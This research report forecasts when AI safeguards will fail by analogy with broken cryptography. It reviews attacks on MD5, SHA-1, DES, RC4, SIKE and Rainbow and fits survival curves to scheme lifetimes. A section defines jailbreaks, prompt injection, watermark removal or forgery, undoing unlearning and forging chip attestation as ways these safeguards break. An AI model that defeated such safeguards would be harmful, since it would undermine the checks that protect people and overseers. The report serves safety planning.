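# Forecasting the failure of AI safeguards from the record of broken cryptography

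## Broken ciphers, AI safeguards and the idea of a dated forecast

SHA-1 is a cryptographic hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic standards for US federal agencies, adopted it in 1995. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a theoretical attack that required too much computation to carry out. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) ran a better attack, described in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, and produced two PDF documents with different contents and the same fingerprint. NIST (2022) plans to end the function's remaining federal uses by 31 December 2030. The first attack on the full function was therefore described ten years after the standard was adopted, an attack was first carried out twelve years after that, and the official end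 is planned for another thirteen years later.

Cryptography has about fifty years of cases like this one, many with dates for each step. AI developers now rely on technical safeguards with a much shorter history, including defences against misuse of chatbots, watermarks on generated images and text, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and chips that can provide evidence of what they are running. How far can the record of broken cryptography predict when such a safeguard will fail, and how early should the people who depend on it prepare a replacement? No published study appears to have completed such a forecast.

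Cryptographers have found it easier to predict the direction of events than the timing. Schneier (2004), in *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, urged everyone to leave SHA-1 about six months before the attack on the full function appeared, and repeated a saying from inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) that "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." When the attack came, Schneier (2005), in *February 2005 Archives*, admitted that he had expected it, but not nearly so soon. According to Stevens and colleagues, he made a more exact forecast in 2012, estimating that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and about $173,000 in 2018, which he thought criminals could afford. Stevens and others, after attacking part of the function on graphics processors, later projected a cost of between $75,000 and $120,000. Schneier's 2012 estimate was too high, but people could check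 it because he had named an event, a year and a price.

### What the schemes do

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length, 160 bits for SHA-1. Even a slight change to the input changes the output drastically, so anyone who knows a file's correct hash can tell whether somebody has altered the file.

A cipher keeps information secret. With a cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the sender uses a key to turn a message into apparent nonsense and the receiver uses the same key to turn it back, so they first need a safe way to share the key. Public-key encryption removes that difficulty by using two related keys. The owner publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other private, since only the private key can decrypt the message. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) notes that knowing the public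 key must not let anyone work out the private one.

Digital signatures also use a key pair. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In practice, the signing software hashes the document and signs the hash, so a weakness in the hash function can undermine the signature too. An attacker who holds two documents with the same hash can persuade someone to sign the harmless one and then attach that signature to the other.

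### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure strength by the work an attacker must do. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2^*n* operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. NIST's glossary defines *security strength* this way.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes 2^80 operations, while the 2017 attack took roughly 2^63. Brute force takes 2^17, or 131,072, times as many operations, a larger gap than the exponents suggest at a glance. A hypothetical machine that computes a trillion hashes a second would need some 38,000 years for brute force and 107 days for the attack.

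The security level considered adequate also rises, even when nobody finds a new attack. *Hash functions* (Mironov, 2005) described 80 bits as acceptable for most applications at the time. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient, and the federal government now requires at least 112 to protect new data.

### Collisions, preimages and lesser flaws

A hash function can be broken in several ways, some much harder than others. A collision is any pair of different inputs with the same hash. A preimage is an input that produces a given hash. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with a particular input and looks for a different one with the same hash.

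Collisions are the easiest to find because the attacker may choose both halves of the pair. The odds work as they do for shared birthdays. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, each with a 1-in-365 chance of a match, so at least one shared birthday is slightly more likely than not. By the same reasoning, as Mironov explains, about 1.2 × 2^(*n*/2) random inputs give better than even odds of a collision in a hash of *n* bits. For SHA-1, which has 160 bits, that is roughly 2^80 inputs. No such shortcut helps with preimages, and finding one for SHA-1 by brute force takes about 2^159 attempts. In practice, too, collision attacks have broken most hash functions and preimage attacks almost none, according to Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*.

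Mironov also describes certificational weaknesses, which are departures from how a good hash function should behave. For example, flipping one input bit should change about half of the output bits, and a function where it doesn't has such a weakness. This doesn't break the function by itself, but it casts doubt on the design.

### A scale of failure

Mironov writes that cryptanalysts consider a scheme broken once some attack beats brute force, even if the scheme remains good enough for some applications. Schneier used the word in this sense when he titled a February 2005 post "SHA-1 Broken", and three days later he told ordinary internet users that they had no cause for panic. A forecast needs finer categories than broken and unbroken. The examples below come from SHA-1 and from MD5, an older, related hash function that Ron Rivest published in 1992.

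| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The designers or a standards body release the full design | SHA-1, 1995 |
| First weakness | Someone publishes a flaw, or an attack on a cut-down version, that leaves the claimed security of the full scheme standing | Early flaws in the core of MD5 |
| Theoretical break | Someone publishes an attack that costs less than the designers' claim but still too much to run | SHA-1, 2005 |
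| Practical break | Someone carries out an attack on the full scheme, or could do so at an affordable cost | SHA-1, 2017 |
| Use by real attackers | Criminals or a state turn the break on a victim | MD5, in the Flame spying software that came to light in 2012 |
| Deprecation | A standards body advises against the scheme while still allowing it | SHA-1 for new digital signatures, 2011 |
| Disallowance | The standards body stops permitting the scheme | SHA-1, end of 2030 (planned) |

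Aurora's earlier scale, *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes*, charts the technical status of hash functions year by year, from peer review through "minor weakness" to "collision found". It also includes a half-joking table of how people react. According to the table, when a serious weakness appears, experts consider a full break inevitable and programmers should migrate, while amateurs point out that nobody has found an actual collision. The chart omits official decisions and real attacks, both of which planners need.

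Whether a break is theoretical or practical depends on the attacker's budget, so any date for a practical break should come with one. Stevens and colleagues call the 2005 attack, at 2^69 operations, purely theoretical. Schneier put it at the far edge of feasibility. Extrapolating from a machine that cryptographers had built to crack an older cipher, he roughly estimated that hardware costing $25 million to $38 million could finish the job in 56 hours. Some governments could have afforded that. Schneier and John Kelsey also had a method for finding second preimages in SHA-1 in 2^106 operations, instead of the 2^160 needed by brute force, but the imaginary machine that computes a trillion hashes a second would still need more than two trillion years to carry it out.

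The stages also do not always occur in order. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures six years before anyone produced a collision, whereas the software industry kept deploying MD5 for over a decade despite its early flaws. A scheme can also fail for one use and remain sound for another. Schneier noted in 2005 that the new attack did not affect HMAC, which authenticates messages with a hash and a secret key, because collisions do not matter there.

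The official terms allow for this. Under a draft of NIST's transition rules, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a data owner may keep using a deprecated algorithm after weighing the risk, and an algorithm is disallowed for a stated purpose. The draft adds a "legacy use" category, which allows software to read or verify old material but not to protect anything new. SHA-1 will need this category because people will have to check old signatures after 2030.

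### Why cryptography has dates

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six rules for military ciphers. The rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a scheme should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) also gives a shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "the enemy knows the system". Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Users can change a stolen key quickly, but changing a stolen design may mean replacing every device that contains it.

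The principle does not oblige anyone to publish. Petitcolas points out that designers need only treat the method as public while they are creating it. Publication is a further step, and it produces the record. Once a design is published, outsiders can attack the exact design people use, and they have professional reasons to try. According to Aurora, top researchers start serious work on a hash function when it wins general acceptance, because breaking it would bring them international fame. In their dated papers, researchers name the target and state how many operations the attack takes. Anyone can calculate beforehand how many operations brute force would take, so readers can usually agree on whether a paper reports a break.

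Secrecy makes this record incomplete. The NSA designed the original Secure Hash Algorithm, now known as SHA-0, which came out in 1993. Two years later, Schneier recalls, the agency changed it to make SHA-1, citing a weakness that it refused to explain, so historians don't know when the weakness was found. The Flame malware is a worse case, because its makers forged a signature with a secret attack on MD5. The date of a published break is therefore only the latest a scheme could have failed, and somebody may have broken it years earlier.

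### Four AI safeguards

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the technical safeguards now in use and finds that none reliably prevents harm in every setting. Four of these safeguards are worth comparing with cryptography.

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as give instructions for a crime. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training models on known attacks and by filtering their inputs and outputs. A practical break would be a method that an ordinary attacker has the resources to use and that reliably gets harmful help from the deployed system with all its defences running.

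Watermarks are faint patterns that an AI system leaves in its output, such as a slight bias in word choice or a regularity across pixels. They let a detector identify AI-generated material, which makes it harder to pass off as human work or a genuine photograph. A practical break means removing the mark with little effort and without spoiling the content, or forging it on content that the system never produced.

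Unlearning is a safeguard that uses extra training to suppress a particular capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter and the developer cannot recall. Unlearning has failed in practice if someone with the downloaded model can restore the capability for much less than it would cost to build it by other means.

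Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the hardware and software it is running. A regulator or customer could use it to catch a data-centre operator who runs one program while reporting another. A practical break of attestation is a valid signature on a false statement, which an operator might obtain by extracting the chip's private key.

Attestation is the closest of the four to cryptography because it uses a digital signature with a security level in bits, although the chip around the signature has no such level. The other three have no comparable measure. Nobody can say that a jailbreak should take 2^80 attempts, so "theoretical break" has no precise meaning for a jailbreak defence. Developers tend to report success rates instead. Bengio and colleagues plot how often prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) succeeded within ten attempts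 against models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over the period but stayed relatively high. The age of a jailbreak defence is also hard to define. SHA-1 remained the same function from 1995 onwards, but developers keep retraining their models against newly discovered jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether an updated defence is an old safeguard or a new one.

### Forecasting from a reference class

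A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting rate. The forecaster first asks how often, or how soon, the event happened in broadly similar cases, then adjusts for what is different about the current one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty hash functions came into wide use and eight of them suffered a practical break within fifteen years. The starting estimate for a new hash function would be a 40% chance of a practical break in the same period. A forecaster might lower it because the new design has a longer output, or raise it because the design borrows from one that has already failed. Using a starting rate guards against the common error of studying one scheme closely, finding no flaw and concluding that none will turn up. But the rate depends heavily on which cases go into the class and on what counts as failure.

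Both difficulties surfaced in a cryptography mailing-list thread, *BLAKE2*, where one contributor reviewed SHA-1 and its successor family SHA-2 and suggested that a hash function has a maximum practical lifetime of around 15 years. Another objected that the list should include SHA-0, which had lasted "about a month" (two years would be fairer). The reply was that failed proposals are plentiful and that the estimate covered only "the best of the best". The treatment of SHA-2 also changed during the exchange. It was first counted as having come under suspicion by about 2012, but the suspicion was later said to have eased, so SHA-2 supplied only a minimum lifetime. Anyone who forecasts for AI has to make the same choice of class. A chatbot filter that ships after a few months of private testing probably has more in common with the failed proposals than with AES, which NIST chose through an open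 competition, and a forecast based on the record of AES would greatly overestimate the filter's lifetime.

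## How hash functions, ciphers and public-key schemes were broken

Researchers broke the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, the shared-key ciphers DES and RC4, and the public-key schemes SIKE and Rainbow, which were designed to resist quantum computers. Users' notice ranged from decades to almost none. Over the same years, AES, SHA-2 and the preimage resistance of most hash functions have not been broken, and a forecast needs these cases as much as the failures.

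### MD5

MD5 processes a file in blocks of 512 bits. A routine called the compression function mixes each block into a 128-bit running value, and the value left after the last block is the hash. The standard fixes the starting value, so an attacker cannot choose it.

The earliest attacks did not start from the running value that MD5 specifies. In 1993, a year after MD5 was published, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found pairs of running values from which the same block leads to the same result. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found two different blocks that collide from a single running value, but he had to choose that value himself. Mironov estimates that the attacks took 2^16 and 2^34 operations, which ordinary computers could manage. Neither attack produced two files with the same MD5 hash, but Dobbertin advised designers to stop choosing MD5 for new signature systems.

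Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented real collisions in MD5 in August 2004. Swimmer and Poritz (2004) reported in *Hash Woes* that finding one took just over an hour on a multiprocessor IBM machine. The method is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which follows the difference between two messages through the function's 64 steps. The attacker picks a small difference and works out what values certain internal bits must take for it to cancel. The attacker then chooses the message so that the conditions in the early steps hold, which leaves only the later ones to chance. The first pair of message blocks leaves a small difference in the running value, and the second pair removes it.

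These collisions had limited use because the colliding blocks looked like noise and everything around them had to be identical. A website certificate is a file that certifies a website's identity and is signed by a certification authority that browsers trust. Swimmer and Poritz thought these certificates might well be safe because the authority supplies part of the contents, which an attacker would have to know in advance.

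Both obstacles had been overcome by the end of 2008. In 2007, Marc Stevens and colleagues published a chosen-prefix collision attack, in which the attacker chooses two different beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used an improved version against a real certificate authority. They collected about 30,000 certificates from trusted authorities and found that some 9,000 still carried MD5 signatures, 97% of them from RapidSSL. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the final button, so the team could predict the serial number and time stamp three days ahead. They bought extra certificates to advance the serial number to the one they had predicted.

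The main computation took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, and the team spent $657 on certificates. On the fourth weekend they got a signature that was also valid for a second certificate, which made them a certification authority and let them impersonate any website. They had backdated the second certificate to August 2004 so that nobody could misuse it. According to Stevens, the affected authorities stopped using MD5 within hours of the presentation.

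The same kind of attack helped the spying software Flame, which researchers discovered in May 2012, to spread by posing as a Windows update. According to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), one of the company's licensing services still issued certificates signed with MD5. Those certificates contained a field that newer versions of Windows would reject, so the attackers used a collision to move the signature onto a certificate without that field. The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010, which suggests that the forgery was more than two years old when Flame was discovered.

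The makers of the Flame malware used their own attack on MD5. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of it from the one surviving certificate and estimated that it took 2^49.3 operations, or about 40,000 hours on a single processor core. The best public method needed about 27 times less computation. Fillinger and Stevens saw clear expertise in the attack but no sign of techniques superior to those in the open literature. The case shows that a well-funded secret attacker can have worse methods than academics and still succeed, because the target was still using MD5 years after it was publicly broken.

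### SHA-1

SHA-1 has 80 steps and a longer output, and it took much longer to break. It splits each message block into 16 words and expands them into 80, one for each step. An attacker who flips a bit in one of these words can cancel the effect with corrections over the next five steps. Cryptanalysts call this six-step pattern a local collision. A full attack combines many local collisions, and each works only with some probability, so the attacker wants as few as possible. But the expansion rule links the 80 words, so changing one forces changes in others.

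Earlier researchers had imposed three conditions on where local collisions could start, and under those conditions an attack on the full SHA-1 seemed out of reach. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005), in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, dropped all three. To beat brute force, an attack had to use fewer than about 27 local collisions after the first 20 steps, and their search found a pattern with 25. This pattern required a very complicated path through the early steps, which they worked out separately. Like the MD5 attack, theirs uses two blocks. They estimated that it would take under 2^69 operations, and they tested the techniques by finding real collisions in a 58-step version, which took about 2^33 operations.

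Later in 2005 Wang and others announced an improved attack on SHA-1, estimated to take 2^63 operations. Cochran (2007), in *Notes on the Wang et al. 2^63 SHA-1 Differential Path*, observed that the details had still not been vetted, and his own check left part of the error analysis unverified. A 2013 attack lowered the estimate to 2^61. Karpman (2018), in *Finding collisions for SHA-1*, reports that his group found a collision in the compression function in October 2015, but only from two different starting values that it had chosen. The first collision in SHA-1 itself followed on 15 January 2017. The computation took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time. Renting the graphics cards alone would have cost about $110,000 at the cheapest spot prices and $560,000 at list price.

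A chosen-prefix collision followed in 2020, in Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. It took 900 graphics cards two months and cost $75,000, though they estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and a plain collision only $11,000. They used the collision to make two encryption keys with different owners' names but the same SHA-1 hash, so that a third party's signature certifying one key would also be valid for the other. In 2008 Sotirov and colleagues had written that experts thought SHA-1 likely to share MD5's fate "before long". The type of attack they had used on MD5 was carried out on SHA-1 eleven years later.

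### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) failed because its key was too short. IBM developed the cipher. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the US government published it for comment in March 1975 and issued it as a standard in 1977. The 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, but critics objected to its length from the start. In 1976 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, held a workshop on how to design a machine to recover DES keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their own design in June 1977. Clayton recounts that the machine would have cost $20 million and recovered one key a day.

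Mathematical attacks on DES came later and mattered less. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published an attack that needed about 2^47 samples of matching plain and encrypted text. In 1994 he cut that to about 2^43, still some 70 terabytes encrypted under a single key. Few attackers could collect that much, so trying every key remained the best practical method. A machine designed in detail in 1993 would have cost $1 million and used 57,600 special chips to find a key in three and a half hours on average.

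In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and two companies built a working DES-cracking machine for about $250,000. It tested 90 billion keys a second, according to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, and won a $10,000 prize by finding a key in 56 hours. A full search at that speed takes about nine days, so the builders were lucky to find the key after testing a quarter of the possibilities. Volunteers pooling idle computers had taken months to recover a DES key the year before.

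The EFF's machine cost an eightieth as much as the one proposed in 1977, but it was slower. It tested only an eighth as many keys per second per dollar as the 1993 paper design, despite being five years newer. Paper designs leave out many of the costs of building a real one-off machine, so a forecaster who takes their estimates as the actual cost of an attack will tend to predict the break too early. In a foreword to the EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) wrote that "cryptosystems have nine lives" and predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in it.

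### RC4

The stream cipher RC4 turns a key into a long run of random-looking bytes, which the sender combines with the message. Ron Rivest designed it in 1987, and his company kept it secret until somebody posted the code anonymously to a mailing list in September 1994. A year later, Andrew Roos reported that the first output bytes reveal information about the key.

That flaw mattered most in Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi. WEP built the key for each packet by joining a short, publicly visible number to a secret that rarely changed. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that for certain visible numbers, the first output byte indicates the correct value of a byte of the secret about 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance. Attackers usually know how a packet begins, so they can work out that output byte. Over enough packets,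 the correct value turns up more often than the others. Another team made the attack work on a real network that summer, using several million packets. By 2007 about 40,000 packets gave a 50% chance of recovering the secret, and the calculation took less than a minute. Thieves who stole more than 45 million card numbers from the retailer TJX, starting in 2005, reportedly got in through a shop's WEP network.

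RC4 resisted practical attacks for some 14 years longer in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, because TLS creates a fresh key for every connection. Its use in TLS grew after 2011, when an attack on the other common TLS ciphers led administrators to switch to RC4. It protected about half of all TLS traffic in 2013, when researchers showed how to exploit small biases in its output. If a browser sends the same login cookie repeatedly, an attacker can combine these biases to recover it. The first attacks needed so many repetitions that they were barely practical. In 2015 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens recovered a cookie with 94% success from about 1.2 billion encryptions, which they could collect in 75 hours.

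### SIKE and Rainbow

SIKE grew out of a key-exchange method called SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. SIDH's security depends on secret maps between elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. Each user picks a secret map, applies it to a public starting curve and publishes the resulting curve. Finding the map from the two curves alone appears to be very hard. But to agree on a shared secret, the two users must also publish where their maps send certain points, and this extra information worried some researchers from early on.

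Steven Galbraith and colleagues showed in 2016 that a dishonest partner could recover a reused SIDH key by sending malformed messages. SIKE, which was based on SIDH, included a check that blocked this attack. In 2017 Christophe Petit used the extra points in SIDH public keys to break versions of the scheme with lopsided parameters. Others extended his work in 2021, but the attack still did not work on SIKE's parameters.

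On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant schemes. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a program that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest parameter set in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997, fourteen years before the appearance of SIDH, the key exchange underlying SIKE. The attacker guesses the first small step of the secret map and uses the published points to glue two curves into a two-dimensional object. Kani's theorem gives a test for whether that object splits apart again in a particular way, which in practice happens only if the guess is right. The attacker can then confirm the key one step at a time instead of searching every combination. Larger keys help very little, and the program broke even SIKE's largest parameter set in under a day.

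Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. Its public key is a large set of quadratic equations, and signing a message means solving them. The signer can do this easily because they know a secret way to sort the variables into layers. Olivier Billet and Henri Gilbert published an attack on the original parameters in 2006, and after further attacks the designers chose larger ones. In 2017 Electric Coin Company still listed Rainbow among the signature schemes it rated safe even against a quantum computer, though not against a breakthrough in the mathematics of public-key schemes.

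In October 2020 Ward Beullens published attacks that reduced the computation needed to break Rainbow's lowest security level by a factor of about a million. In February 2022 he found a way to guess at the hidden layers that succeeds about once in 16 tries and leaves a much smaller set of equations to solve. Running on a laptop, his program took 53 hours on average to recover a key for the parameters that the designers had submitted to the competition's second round. They had since enlarged those parameters, but the new attack was also better than earlier ones against the larger versions.

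### Slow decline and sudden collapse

| Scheme | Published | First weakness | Practical break | Years to first weakness | Years from first weakness to practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993, collision from two different running values | 2004 | 1 | 11 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2004, collision in 40 of the 80 steps | 2017 | 9 | 13 |
| DES | 1977 | 1977, design for a $20 million search machine | 1998 | 0 | 21 |
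| RC4 | 1994 (leaked) | 1995, early output related to the key | 2001 in WEP, 2015 in TLS | 1 | 6 in WEP, 20 in TLS |
| SIDH/SIKE | 2011 | 2016, attack on repeatedly used keys | 2022 | 5 | 6 |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2006, attack on the original parameters | 2022 | 1 | 16 |

Some of these dates depend on judgement. The practical break of DES would date to 1997 if the volunteers' search counted, and the version of Rainbow broken in 2022 had different parameters from the one published in 2005. In every row, at least six years separate the first weakness from the practical break, partly because these are well-known schemes that survived long enough to matter. Snefru, a hash function from 1990, was broken within about a year, when differential cryptanalysis became public.

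SIKE failed far more abruptly than the other schemes in the table, but the table does not show this. The difference is clear from how the difficulty of the best attack on each full scheme changed over time. For SHA-1, the best attack went from 2^80 operations to 2^69 in 2005 and 2^61 in 2013, and someone later carried out an attack. For DES, the number of keys never changed, but the price of testing them fell as chips improved. Anyone could have extrapolated either trend. SIKE's smallest parameter set was meant to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, and on 29 July 2022 no published attack contradicted that. An attack published the next day broke it in an hour on one core.

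MD5 is usually counted as a slow decline. Its users had eleven years of warning, but all of it came from attacks on the compression function. Until the 2004 collisions, no published attack on the full function took fewer than the 2^64 operations needed for brute force. The main difference from SIKE is that Dobbertin's attack applied to the compression function, which every MD5 user relied on, whereas Petit's applied to versions of SIDH that nobody planned to use. Outsiders could reasonably read Petit's attack as a sign that the designers had chosen their parameters well.

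The structure of the schemes probably explains much of this. Ciphers and hash functions repeat a simple step dozens of times, so attackers can break 40 steps, then 58, then all 80, and publish as they go. SIKE depended on one highly structured mathematical problem, and a single theorem removed the difficulty at every key size. Not all public-key schemes collapse like this. RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, has weakened gradually since the 1970s. Mathematicians had already studied factoring for centuries by then, while the problem behind SIKE had been under attack for only eleven years when SIKE was broken. Rainbow falls between the two, since it was repeatedly damaged and repaired for 15 years and then broken over 16 months.

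### The schemes that held

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen published the cipher that became AES in 1998, and NIST made it a standard in 2001. Its shortest key has 128 bits, which gives 2^72 times as many keys as DES and rules out the kind of search the EFF ran. The designers had also studied the attacks on DES and could show that the known forms of differential and linear cryptanalysis would not work against the full cipher.

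Some cryptographers distrusted the neat algebraic structure of AES, and in 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk proposed an attack that exploited it. Later analysis found that the attack does not work as they had hoped. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich found an attack on the 256-bit version, but it requires the victim to encrypt data under several keys that are mathematically related in a special way, which well-designed software never does. The best-known general attack, from 2011, finds a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 operations, nearly four times faster than brute force. At a trillion operations a second, it would still take about three billion billion years.

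Under Mironov's strict definition, AES has been broken since 2011, because an attack published that year is faster than brute force. The attack has not led anyone to stop using AES. A forecaster would record AES as failing after 13 years if theoretical breaks count, but as surviving for more than 25 years if only practical breaks count.

Preimage resistance has an even better record. Of the 21 hash functions in Electric Coin Company's survey, which runs to 2017, nine were unsafe against collisions and two more were doubtful, but only Snefru had a practical preimage attack. MD5 collisions take seconds to find, while the best preimage attack on MD5 in the survey needs 2^123 operations and a vast amount of memory. Differential cryptanalysis suits collision attackers because they control the difference between the two messages, whereas a preimage attacker has to match a hash that somebody else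 has fixed.

Experts did not foresee the gap between collision and preimage attacks. Swimmer and Poritz wrote in 2004 that preimage attacks were thought likely to follow soon after collision attacks, as had begun to happen with MD4, the function on which MD5 was based. That forecast was too pessimistic, and the same article was too optimistic about certificates.

SHA-2 is the most instructive survivor because so many people expected it to fail. NIST published this family, which includes SHA-256, in the early 2000s as a successor to SHA-1 with longer outputs and the same general design as SHA-1, MD4 and MD5. Within about a year, in 2004 and 2005, Wang and others broke or badly weakened most of its older relatives, and SHA-2 seemed likely to be next. Schneier called it only "a good stopgap" in 2004 and asked for a competition to find a new hash function. When NIST launched one in 2007, it said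 it had no specific reason to think an attack on SHA-2 was imminent but warned, in a passage that Aurora quotes, that a successful attack "could have catastrophic effects for digital signatures." Sotirov and colleagues expected the winner, SHA-3, to become the usual choice for the following decade. NIST picked the winner in 2012, but SHA-2 remained unbroken and most users stayed with it.

The most likely reason is the rule that expands each block into the words for the separate steps. Mironov identified this in 2005 as the most important difference between SHA-2 and SHA-1. SHA-0, the withdrawn first version of SHA-1, shows how much the rule matters, because the two differ only by one rotation of bits that SHA-1 added to the expansion. Without the rotation, bits in different positions never mix, so an attacker looking for a good pattern of local collisions has only 2^16 candidates to check,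 compared with as many as 2^512 in SHA-1. Wang's team could break SHA-0 in 2^39 operations but needed 2^69 for SHA-1, about a billion times as many.

SHA-2 takes this much further. Its expansion combines several shifts and rotations with addition, whose carries depend on the message. A small change spreads quickly, and an attacker can no longer find one fixed pattern that holds for every message. SHA-256's longer output also raises the work of finding a collision by brute force to 2^128 operations.

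None of the nine hash functions in Electric Coin Company's survey that date from 2000 or later had been broken by a collision attack. The company offers two explanations. Designers may have learned how to build secure hash functions some time between 1996 and 2000, or the survey may just reflect a 17-year lull in successful attacks. Later work on SHA-256 favours the first explanation. In 2013 researchers described a theoretical collision attack on 31 of its 64 steps, but no team produced an actual collision for those 31 steps until 2024. On SHA-1, by contrast, Wang's team went from a practical attack on 58 steps to a theoretical one on all 80 in a single paper.

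## Estimating how long a scheme lasts

An estimate of how long schemes last must include AES, SHA-2 and the other designs that nobody has broken, although nobody knows how long they will hold. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They call these cases censored, meaning that they know only a minimum lifetime for each. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use such cases. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies it to software flaws, and *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) applies it to cryptographic schemes.

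### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The calculation goes through the ages at which schemes broke, from the youngest to the oldest. At each of these ages, *n* is the number of schemes known to have reached it unbroken, and *d* is the number that broke at it. The fraction that got past that age is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying the fractions together gives the estimated share of schemes still unbroken at age *t*:

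S(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all break ages up to *t*

Unbroken schemes count toward *n* up to their current age. CSIDH, a relative of SIDH published in 2018, was seven years old and unbroken in 2025. It counts among the schemes that got past age six, but it drops out of the calculation before age nine because there is no evidence yet of how it will fare at that age. This is fair only if the schemes that drop out face the same later risks as the ones that stay in.

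Gupta and Rana follow 22 cases to 2025, some of them particular schemes and others the mathematical problems on which schemes rest. Attackers had broken ten, at an average age of 12.5 years. That average underestimates how long a scheme lasts because it leaves out the twelve unbroken cases. Treating those as if they had all failed in 2025 gives a median of 14.5 years, which is still too short. Saying that 12 of the 22, or 55%, last indefinitely errs in the other direction, since it gives seven-year-old CSIDH the same weight as 48-year-old RSA.

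Several of the ten broken cases have not appeared earlier in this report. Merkle–Hellman was an early public-key scheme. Matsumoto–Imai, HFE and SFLASH belong to the same broad family as Rainbow. GGH and NTRUSign are signature schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

| Age at break | Scheme | Unbroken on reaching this age (*n*) | Breaks (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | S |
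|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Merkle–Hellman, SFLASH | 22 | 2 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 9 | GGH | 19 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.861 |
| 11 | SIDH | 17 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.811 |
| 12 | MD5 | 15 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.757 |
| 13 | NTRUSign | 14 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.703 |
| 14 | MD4 | 12 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.644 |
| 15 | Matsumoto–Imai/HFE | 11 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.585 |
| 17 | Rainbow | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.520 |
| 22 | SHA-1 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.446 |

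Between ages six and nine, *n* falls from 22 to 19 because two schemes break and CSIDH, still unbroken, leaves the count. Five more unbroken schemes leave at ages 9, 11, 13, 15 and 20. If one scheme breaks and another leaves at the same age, the one leaving still counts in *n* for that row. The median lifetime is 22 years, the age at which survival first falls below one half. The six older schemes are all unbroken, so the curve stays at 0.446 after that.

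The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten breaks. Adding up *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)) over the nine rows gives 0.0758, the approximate variance of the logarithm of S(22). Gupta and Rana report this figure as the variance of the survival estimate itself, which is about 0.015. The square root of 0.0758 is 0.275, and 1.96 times that is 0.54, so the 95% interval runs from 0.446 × e^−0.54 to 0.446 × e^0.54, or about 0.26 to 0.77. Gupta and Rana report the same range from resampling their data. Applying the formula at every age gives a 95% interval for the median that starts at 14 years and has no upper limit.

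### Errors and choices in the dates

The median depends heavily on SHA-1. Survival is 0.52 just before SHA-1's row and 0.45 after it, so if nobody had paid for the 2017 collision, the curve would never have reached one half and there would be no median. Gupta and Rana date the break to that collision. Someone who cares about theoretical breaks would use the 2005 attack, which came when SHA-1 was ten years old. Survival is then 0.53 at 15 years and 0.47 at 17, so the median falls from 22 years to 17.

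Several other dates look too late:

- **Merkle–Hellman (1978).** The listed age of six comes from the 1984 journal version of Adi Shamir's attack. He had presented it in 1982, at age four.
- **MD4 (1990).** The listed age of 14 comes from the collisions that Wang's team announced in 2004, but Dobbertin had published MD4 collisions in 1996, at age six.
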